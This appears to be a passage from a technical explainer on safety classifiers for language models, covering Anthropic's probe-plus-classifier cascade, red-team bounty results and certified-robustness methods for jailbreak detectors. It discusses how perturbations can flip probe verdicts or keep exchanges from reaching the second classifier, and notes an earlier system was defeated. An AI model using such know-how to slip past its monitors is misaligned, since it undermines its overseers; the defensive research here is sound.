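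Each exchange has only one training label, but a harmful exchange often starts with harmless text. If the same opening appears in a harmful and a harmless exchange, ordinary logistic regression pushes the opening's predicted probability of harm towards 50%. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight the loss at each position in proportion to exp(z̄), where z̄ is the probe's average score over the window at that position. A position with an average of 3 gets e⁵, or about 148, times the weight of one with an average of −2. The probe can therefore score the opening as harmless without adding much to the loss, even when the exchange is labelled harmful. A high score anywhere in a harmless exchange adds a lot to the loss, which suits a system in which one alarm stops the reply.

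The windows and the weighting each lowered the attack success rate, and using both lowered it the most.

### Adding a separately trained classifier

Cunningham and colleagues compared the probe with two language models trained as classifiers, Claude Haiku 4.5 and an internal model about a third of its size. Attacks succeeded less often against the probe than against the smaller classifier, and only slightly more often than against the larger one. In Anthropic's 2025 study, Cunningham and colleagues had found linear probes comparable only to a separate classifier 2% of the monitored model's size. But the new probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did.

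Anthropic combined the classifiers in pairs by taking a weighted average of their scores. The probe and the Haiku classifier together had the lowest attack success rate, well below that of either alone. Combining the two language models helped only modestly, although it needed more computation.

The likely reason is that the probe and the Haiku classifier order the same exchanges less similarly than the two language models do, as measured by rank correlation. This was true even though the probe had learned from the scores of another language-model classifier, made from Claude Sonnet 4, so its different inputs and simpler form seem to matter more than the source of its labels. Anthropic's post about the system, *next generation constitutional classifiers*, calls the probe and the separate classifier "complementary".

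This comparison isolates the effect of averaging, since the exchanges and the limit on false alarms stayed the same. However, the team chose each pair's weights on the test data, which favours the ensembles, although equal weights did almost as well when combining the probe with the Haiku classifier. If the 1.4% refers to all 7,000 exchanges, the probe missed only about 100, so differences between the best systems may come from a few dozen cases.

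When scores are averaged, their scale also matters. Multiplying a lone probe's weights and constant by ten doesn't change its verdicts, but in an average with the other classifier's score, the probe's score would then determine the verdict almost every time. A developer therefore has to put the scores on comparable scales or adjust the ensemble's weights.

### What the complete system achieved

The deployed system is a cascade, like Google's, but the probe keeps some influence after passing a case on. When its score exceeds a threshold, the Haiku classifier reads the exchange, and the final score is

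0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Suppose the probe's score is 1.5, as in the running example, the classifier's is 2 and the final threshold is 0. The final score is then 1.7. A perturbation that changes only the probe's score would have to lower it to −1.6 to bring the final score to zero. With a weight vector of length 0.5, this takes a perturbation of length 6.3, compared with 3 for the probe on its own. But if the cascade passes on only exchanges that the probe scores above −1, as in the last section's example, a perturbation of length 5 keeps the exchange from reaching the classifier.

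The table compares the system with its predecessors. A high-risk vulnerability is a method that got answers to more than five of eight dangerous test questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. Red-teamers, who searched for such methods, could earn up to $35,000.

| System | Relative computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Traffic flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
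| Separate classifiers for prompts and replies | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 in 226,000 attempts | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 attempts | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier averaged | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 attempts | 0.050% |

The final system uses about a fortieth as much compute as the single classifier for whole exchanges. Anthropic estimates that it takes roughly 1% of the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the system, and none found a method that worked on all eight questions.

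Averaging explains little of the saving in compute. The change to a cascade, newer models and more efficient software had already cut compute by a factor of 5.4, to 27.8. In that version, the small first classifier used about 77% of the compute and passed about 10% of traffic to the larger one. Replacing the first classifier with a probe that uses almost no compute leaves the other 23%. The probe passes on only 5.5% of traffic, which reduces this to about 13%. Taking 13% of 27.8 gives the final 3.5, so these two changes account for the whole of the last reduction. Averaging itself adds almost no compute, because the probe has already computed its score.

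The ensemble also did not clearly reduce false alarms. Anthropic compares the final system's 0.05% with a refusal rate of 0.38% for its original classifiers. But the team's own version of the older design had a flag rate of only 0.073%, and the two intermediate systems flagged less than the final one. These figures come from different weeks of traffic, so small differences may not mean much.

The red-teaming results don't show whether averaging made the system more robust. Judging by the vulnerability rates, the clearest improvement came earlier, when a single classifier began reading prompts and replies together, which cut the rate by about half. The last step lowered it from 8.8 to 5.1 per million attempts, but the second figure is based on only one vulnerability. If the true rate had stayed at 8.8, the chance of finding one or none in 198,000 attempts would have been about 48%, assuming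 independent attempts. Even at the oldest system's rate, it would have been 12%. The last step also changed several things at once, including the first stage and the Claude model that the classifiers protected.

The best evidence for averaging is the test on the 7,000 stored exchanges. Nobody had adapted those attacks to the probe, so the test doesn't measure how well the ensemble resists attackers who know how it works. Experts outside the bounty programme defeated the earlier two-stage system, using automated tools and substantial effort.

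### Requiring several windows to agree

An ensemble can also combine readings from different parts of one conversation. Averaging over many tokens already protected probes from typing errors near the end of a message. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) uses a related idea to reduce false alarms from technical vocabulary. It argues that probes trained like Anthropic's still depend too heavily on a few high-scoring tokens, such as the name of a pathogen in a harmless biology question.

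Their probe also averages token scores over windows of 16 tokens. In training, it then averages the scores of the eight highest-scoring windows and applies the ordinary logistic loss to that average. If the top window scores 6 and the next seven highest each score −1, the average is about −0.1, so the exchange counts as harmless.

An added penalty discourages isolated spikes. It gives each window a weight of pₜ = σ(z̄ₜ/2), where z̄ₜ is the window's score, and computes the weighted variance

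Σ pₜ(z̄ₜ − μ)² / Σ pₜ

where μ is the weighted mean of the scores. Low-scoring windows have little weight, so the penalty is large mainly when the suspicious windows have very uneven scores. He and colleagues apply it only to harmless exchanges, because a harmful exchange may really contain an isolated request, with the details following much later.

On biology tests with Llama-3.1-8B, the method improved the catch rate at a 1% false-alarm rate by 35.55% over Anthropic's training method, while AUROC rose only from 0.974 to 0.982. The table shows results for the method's two parts separately on chemistry tests. The scores are the area under the curve at low false-alarm rates, the measure used in Anthropic's 2025 study, expressed as a percentage.

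| Training method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's method | 78.9 | 73.5 | 76.4 |
| Eight highest windows | 81.0 | 75.5 | 77.6 |
| Eight highest windows, penalty on harmless exchanges | 81.7 | 76.2 | 78.1 |
| Eight highest windows, penalty on all exchanges | 81.0 | 74.7 | 77.0 |

Requiring several windows to agree accounts for most of the improvement. The penalty adds 0.5 to 0.7 points when it applies only to harmless exchanges, but removes some of the gain when it applies to all exchanges. These differences are small compared with the variation between training runs, which had a standard deviation of over 2.5 points for Llama. However, the first three rows are in the same order for all three models.

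The gains were largest on a private set of biology conversations, where harmful and harmless exchanges are hard to tell apart. With Llama, the new probe scored 68.3 there by the same measure, compared with 53.5 for the best other probe and 19.6 for the design Google selected for Gemini. With Gemma, its lead over the best alternative was less than a point. On conversations about general high-stakes situations, it was only 0.3 to 1.1 points better than Anthropic's method, and some simpler probes did better. Those conversations averaged about 300 tokens, compared with 3,000 for the weapons-related ones, so there was less text in which a consistent pattern could appear.

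The eight windows can overlap, which weakens the requirement. Eight consecutive windows cover only 23 tokens and share nine of them, so a high enough score on one of those nine can raise the scores of all eight windows. Requiring windows that don't overlap would be a stricter test of agreement, but it could miss short harmful passages.

The choice of activations to probe mattered more than the method of combining the windows. Activations in this kind of model are running totals to which each layer adds the outputs of two components, attention and the MLP. In the chemistry tests, probing the MLP outputs instead of the running totals raised the score by 6.6 to 12 points. For biology, attention outputs worked best in two of the three models. An ensemble could use both kinds of output, but He and colleagues did not test this.

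All the windows also share one weight vector, so agreement between them can't correct an error in the weights. The new probe still did worse on long professional conversations full of technical terms, where harmless text can score high in window after window. A separately trained classifier is more likely to correct such errors if it doesn't rely on the same vocabulary.

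## A detector with a certificate: what can be proved about a verdict

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation below a stated size, called the certified radius, changes the verdict on a particular example. It rules out flips from untested changes below that size, which tests with typos, rounding errors or reworded prompts can't do.

### The margin is already a certificate

For a linear probe, the certified radius is the margin. This radius is exact because a slightly longer perturbation along w flips the verdict. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of certification methods, calls linear classifiers trivially certifiable. If the perturbation is limited separately in each entry, as in the digits experiment, the radius is |f(x)| / ‖w‖₁. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses the same formula to certify a model's choice between candidate tokens, replacing w with the difference between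 two tokens' weight vectors.

This certificate suits the small changes a server makes. The rounding shifts Khatri measured on prompts would typically be at most 1.3 long in the running example, well inside the margin of 3, so no shift of that size can flip the verdict, whatever its direction. An operator who has measured the largest rounding shift on their own hardware can check each verdict with one division. The certificate doesn't cover replies in which rounding has changed the text.

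A certificate also does not show whether the verdict is right. *Lipschitz Thinking* points out that a certificate for a confidently wrong verdict guarantees only that the verdict stays wrong under small changes. For example, the mildly worded harmful request from the section on reworded prompts is wrongly classified as "harmless", and that verdict has a certified radius of 2.5.

### Why the certificate doesn't reach the text

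Users change text, and the language model lies between the text and the activation. Suppose a change of length δ in the token embeddings can move the activation by at most Lδ. The number L is called a Lipschitz constant. The verdict then can't flip as long as

δ < |f(x)| / (L‖w‖)

so the more the model can amplify a change, the smaller the radius. A single typo in a ten-token message can move the activation by 8.2 in the running example, nearly three times the margin.

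The hard part is proving a useful value for L. The simplest method multiplies together the limits on how much each layer can amplify a change. If each of 32 layers could at most double a change, L would be 2³², or about 4.3 billion, and a margin of 3 would certify only input changes shorter than 0.0000000007. The true amplification is probably far smaller, since one change is unlikely to hit the worst case in every layer. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) notes that such bounds tend to be very loose on expressive networks, and that computing the limit around one input is intractable for networks in general.

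### Randomised smoothing

Their alternative, randomised smoothing, needs no knowledge of the network's insides. It makes many copies of an input, adds independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to every entry, classifies each copy and returns the most common verdict. Let p be the probability that a noisy copy gets this verdict. With two classes, no perturbation shorter than

σΦ⁻¹(p)

can change the smoothed verdict. Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, Φ⁻¹(84%) is about 1 and Φ⁻¹(97.7%) is about 2.

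To prove this, Cohen and colleagues look for the classifier that a perturbation r would hurt most, given only p. It turns out to be a linear classifier whose boundary is at right angles to r. For that classifier, the perturbation lowers the probability of the original verdict from p to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖r‖/σ)

The probability of the original verdict stays above one half as long as ‖r‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). Any other classifier with the same p gives its original verdict at least as often.

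Now apply this to a linear probe. As in the noise tests of probes, the noise shifts the score by a normally distributed amount with standard deviation σ‖w‖, so the verdict survives with probability

p = Φ(|f(x)| / (σ‖w‖))

This is above one half for every activation off the boundary, so the smoothed probe always agrees with the original. Its certified radius is

σΦ⁻¹(p) = σ × |f(x)| / (σ‖w‖) = |f(x)| / ‖w‖

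The noise level σ cancels out, so the certified radius equals the ordinary margin. In the running example, 84% of noisy copies keep the verdict when σ is 3, which gives a radius of 3 × 1 = 3. When σ is 1.5, 97.7% keep it, which gives the same radius, 1.5 × 2 = 3.

In practice, smoothing a probe certifies a smaller radius than the formula does, because sampling gives only a lower bound on p. Even if all of 100,000 noisy copies get the same verdict, the radius certified with 99.9% confidence is about 3.8σ. With σ = 0.5, this is 1.9, whereas the formula guarantees a radius of 3 without any sampling.

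### Adding the noise before the model

Smoothing can help only if the noise enters before the nonlinear part of the computation, for instance at the token embeddings. The certificate then covers changes to the embeddings and doesn't require a value for L.

But each noisy copy then needs its own run of the language model, so using the probe now takes a lot of compute. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies per certificate, which took 110 seconds per photograph on a fairly small image network. A verdict without a certificate took 100 copies and 0.15 seconds, but the method abstained on 12% of images.

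Noise also lowers accuracy. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the smoothed classifier with σ = 0.25 was 67% accurate, and it correctly classified and certified 49% of the images at a radius of 0.5. With σ = 1, accuracy was 44%, and 12% were certified at a radius of 3. A perturbation of length 1 can change one colour value of one pixel from its minimum to its maximum, or a thousand values by 3% of the range each.

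The noise would have to be very large for the certificate to cover a change of words. Suppose replacing a word moves its embedding by a distance D. With 100,000 copies, σ must be at least D / 3.8. In a model with 4,096 entries per embedding, the noise added to every token then has a length of about 64 × D / 3.8, or 17D. Cohen and colleagues trained their image classifiers on noisy images, and a language model would probably need similar training to make sense of embeddings this noisy.

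Other methods randomise the text itself. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) classifies many random subsets of a message's meaningful tokens. Suppose a message has 100 such tokens and each subset keeps 20. If someone replaces three of them, about 51% of the subsets contain none of the replacements, so at most 49% of the verdicts can change. A message originally flagged in 99.5% of subsets is therefore still flagged in a majority. With four replacements, this argument no longer guarantees a majority. Smaller subsets would extend the guarantee to more replacements but give the classifier less context.

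*CluCERT* (2025) also measures its radius in changed words, which is much closer to what typists and attackers do than a distance between embeddings. However, it counts only replacements, so it doesn't cover added or deleted words. Three replacements in 100 words is also far fewer than in the scattered-typo test by David and colleagues, which put a wrong letter in every second word.

### A detector designed for certification

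Thapliyal (2026), in *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models*, avoids the amplification problem by leaving out the large model. The detector reads token embeddings u₁, u₂ and so on straight from a lookup table. It keeps a hidden state h, a list of eight numbers, which it updates after each token:

h_t = Ah_{t−1} + Bu_t

A and B are matrices learned in training. The final score is a weighted sum of the entries of the hidden state and the last embedding.

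The certificate allows every entry of every embedding to shift by up to δ. For each entry of h, the method tracks the lowest and highest values that such shifts could produce. Let ‖A‖∞ be the largest sum of absolute values in any row of A, and define ‖B‖∞ in the same way. Each token multiplies the half-width of the widest range by at most ‖A‖∞ and then adds at most δ‖B‖∞. If ‖A‖∞ is below 1, the half-width never exceeds

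δ‖B‖∞ / (1 − ‖A‖∞)

however long the text is. This is the contraction condition. For example, suppose the state and the embeddings are single numbers, B is 1 and δ is 0.001. With A = 0.9, the half-width grows from 0.001 to 0.0019 and 0.0027, and levels off at 0.01. With A = 1.1, it reaches 4.4 after 64 tokens.

An example is certified if all its possible scores lie on the correct side of zero. An example correctly classified with a score of 0.5 is certified if the half-width of the range is 0.3, but not if it is 0.6.

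Thapliyal trained the detector on 10,000 online comments to recognise toxic ones, with a penalty whenever ‖A‖∞ exceeded 1. The penalty brought ‖A‖∞ down from 1.091 to 0.999. The table shows how many of the correctly classified test comments were certified.

| Largest shift per entry (δ) | Certified with the penalty | Certified without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 59.2% | 41.0% |
| 0.0002 | 48.6% | 31.0% |
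| 0.0005 | 36.9% | 9.7% |
| 0.001 | 25.7% | 0.3% |
| 0.002 | 12.7% | 0% |

Accuracy stayed level or rose slightly with the penalty. Toxic comments were harder to certify, and only 5.9% were certified at the largest shift even with the penalty. The percentages for toxic comments match counts out of 34, so 5.9% is probably two comments.

Small margins were the main obstacle. Correctly classified toxic comments had an average score of 0.14, while the half-width at δ = 0.001 was mostly between 0.11 and 0.18. Thapliyal concludes that larger margins would help more than further changes to A.

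Some of the theoretical claims are too strong. Thapliyal calls the computed ranges exact, but the true ranges can be narrower, because the computation treats the entries of h as independent when one change to a token moves several of them together. The contraction condition is also sufficient but not necessary. If A has rows (0.5, 0.6) and (0, 0.5), its largest row sum is 1.1, yet the effect of each token still shrinks toward zero and the range stays bounded. The certificates remain valid despite these errors, but they are more conservative than necessary. Because the whole detector is linear, its exact certificate is again the per-entry formula for a linear probe, with one weight for every entry of every embedding.

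### Does the simpler probe lack a certificate?

Thapliyal also trained a larger detector to recognise jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a model to ignore its safety training. This detector has nonlinear parts, and Thapliyal acknowledges that the proof doesn't apply to it. On three benchmarks its AUROC was 0.993, 0.981 and 0.947, while a logistic regression on the average token embedding scored 1.0 on all three. Thapliyal argues that the recurrent design is still worthwhile because the simpler probe can't be certified.

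A linear probe that scores the average of a text's embeddings can be certified. If every entry of every embedding shifts by at most δ, so does every entry of their average. The probe's score f(x) therefore moves by at most δ‖w‖₁, where w is its weight vector, and its exact certified radius is |f(x)| / ‖w‖₁. This holds for any length of text and requires no contraction condition. Thapliyal doesn't report the probe's margins, so we can't tell how large its radii would be.

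The radii in the table are too small to cover typing errors. Thapliyal compared them with the distances between word embeddings and found that 0.0001 was well below the average distance between a word and its misspelling, while 0.001 reached only the closest synonyms. The radii are closer in size to rounding errors. If an embedding's entries are around 0.1, storing them in bfloat16 changes each by up to 0.00024, which the certificate would cover for between 37% and 49% of the correctly classified comments. The certificate offers no protection against someone who can replace whole words, and deliberate substitutions defeated the larger detector on nearly all directly worded requests.

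### Certifying only changes that keep the meaning

A certificate that covers every direction can be too cautious, since translating or paraphrasing a prompt may move its activation in only some of them. *Semantic Fibers and Cross-Gram Interference* (Ahnouch and Elaachak, 2026) describes an activation as a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by how active the feature is, plus a leftover error. The developer declares which changes in feature activity a rewording with the same meaning may cause. Because the score is linear, the developer can then compute the largest drop in score that any of these changes could produce. If that drop is smaller than a flagged prompt's score, the verdict is certified, meaning that none of the declared changes can flip it.

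This can make the radius much larger. Suppose rewordings move the running example's activation only in certain directions, and the part of w in those directions has length 0.05, compared with 0.5 for the whole vector. The radius for such changes is then 1.5 / 0.05 = 30 instead of 3.

Even a small leftover error can use up this gain. If its length is at most η both before and after the rewording, it can move the score by up to 2η‖w‖. An error of 1, or 1% of the activation's length, could lower the score by 1 and cut the radius from 30 to 10. An error of 1.5 would leave no certificate. A guarantee has to allow for the worst case, although in simulations by Ahnouch and Elaachak the actual effect was under 11% of this limit 95% of the time.

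If the certificate fails, a different probe on the same activations may do better. Ahnouch and Elaachak built three artificial datasets on which the original probe was equally sensitive to rewording. Retraining reduced the average change in score by 71% on one dataset, by 13% on another and not at all on the third, where the harmfulness signal lay entirely within the directions that rewording changed. On the dataset with the 13% reduction, there was a probe that rewording didn't affect at all, but its weight vector had a length of 92 and amplified small errors so much that its accuracy was only 52%. A strongly tilted boundary is similarly sensitive to small perturbations.

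For typed or translated variants of a prompt, this certificate is only as good as the declared set of feature changes. Ahnouch and Elaachak warn that a simple ball of changes may include some that no prompt produces, which makes the certificate too cautious. Leaving out changes that prompts do produce is more dangerous. A set measured from a sample of translations may miss the changes made by the next one, and an attacker has no reason to stay inside the set. Nearly all of Ahnouch and Elaachak's tests used artificial data, with one test on a real multilingual model.

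### Certificates for random changes

A guarantee against ordinary typos doesn't have to cover the worst case. In *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026) certify that a classification stays correct for at least 90% of random variants of a prompt. They measure how the variants change the distance to the decision boundary, including the average shift, which need not be zero.

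One version of the certificate uses Chebyshev's inequality, which says that at most a share φ of outcomes can lie more than 1/√φ standard deviations from the average. Suppose typos move the running example's activation towards the boundary by 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.6. For φ = 10%, the margin must be at least 0.5 + 3.2 × 0.6, or about 2.4, so a margin of 3 is enough. For φ = 1%, the required margin rises to 0.5 + 10 × 0.6, or 6.5, so the certificate fails because a margin of 3 is too small.

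Zhou and colleagues tested this on classification tasks such as choosing the right ending for a story. They then trained a small correction that predicts the average shift and subtracts it from the model's output. The table shows the average share of prompts certified at φ = 10%, before and after this correction. The text errors included typos, invisible characters and stray markup.

| Model | Formatting changes, before | Formatting changes, after | Text errors, before | Text errors, after |
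|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.9% | 17.4% | 20.7% | 29.5% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 8.9% | 36.4% | 8.8% | 13.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.4% | 55.7% | 32.4% | 63.8% |

The correction reduced accuracy on unaltered prompts by 3% to 5% of its original value for formatting changes and by 1% to 16% for text errors. In tests, the detector classified variants of the certified prompts correctly almost every time, so the certificates were conservative.

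Zhou and colleagues explain that random changes did so much damage because the activations in each task varied mainly in four or five directions, which leaves little room for the changes to cancel out. In high dimensions, random noise rarely flips a verdict.

They also derive a certificate from a limit γ on how much the model amplifies changes. If each of n inputs shifts randomly by at most c, the output moves, with probability at least 1 − φ, by no more than

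C + cγ√(2n ln(2/φ))

where C is a limit on the average shift. This adds nothing to the worst-case bound. A perturbation whose entries are at most c has a length of at most c√n, so the output can never move by more than cγ√n, which is smaller for every φ. The versions based on measured shifts are more useful, and they also work for parts of a language model that have no finite γ.

Of the certificates for text, this one most closely matches how people mistype, provided that the sampled errors resemble real ones. But allowing 10% of variants to fail is lax for a monitor with a 1% false-alarm limit, and an attacker can deliberately choose a variant that fails.

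The same approach applies on the server side. *ProCerDCL* (2026) checks whether a compiler, which translates a model into faster code for particular hardware, has changed the model's verdicts. It bounds the probability of a disagreement for one stated distribution of inputs, so a compiled model that passes may still disagree with the original in rare cases. Confirming a disagreement rate near one in 10,000 takes millions of runs. For rounding errors that reach the probe without changing the text, comparing the shift with the margin takes less computation and gives a stronger guarantee.
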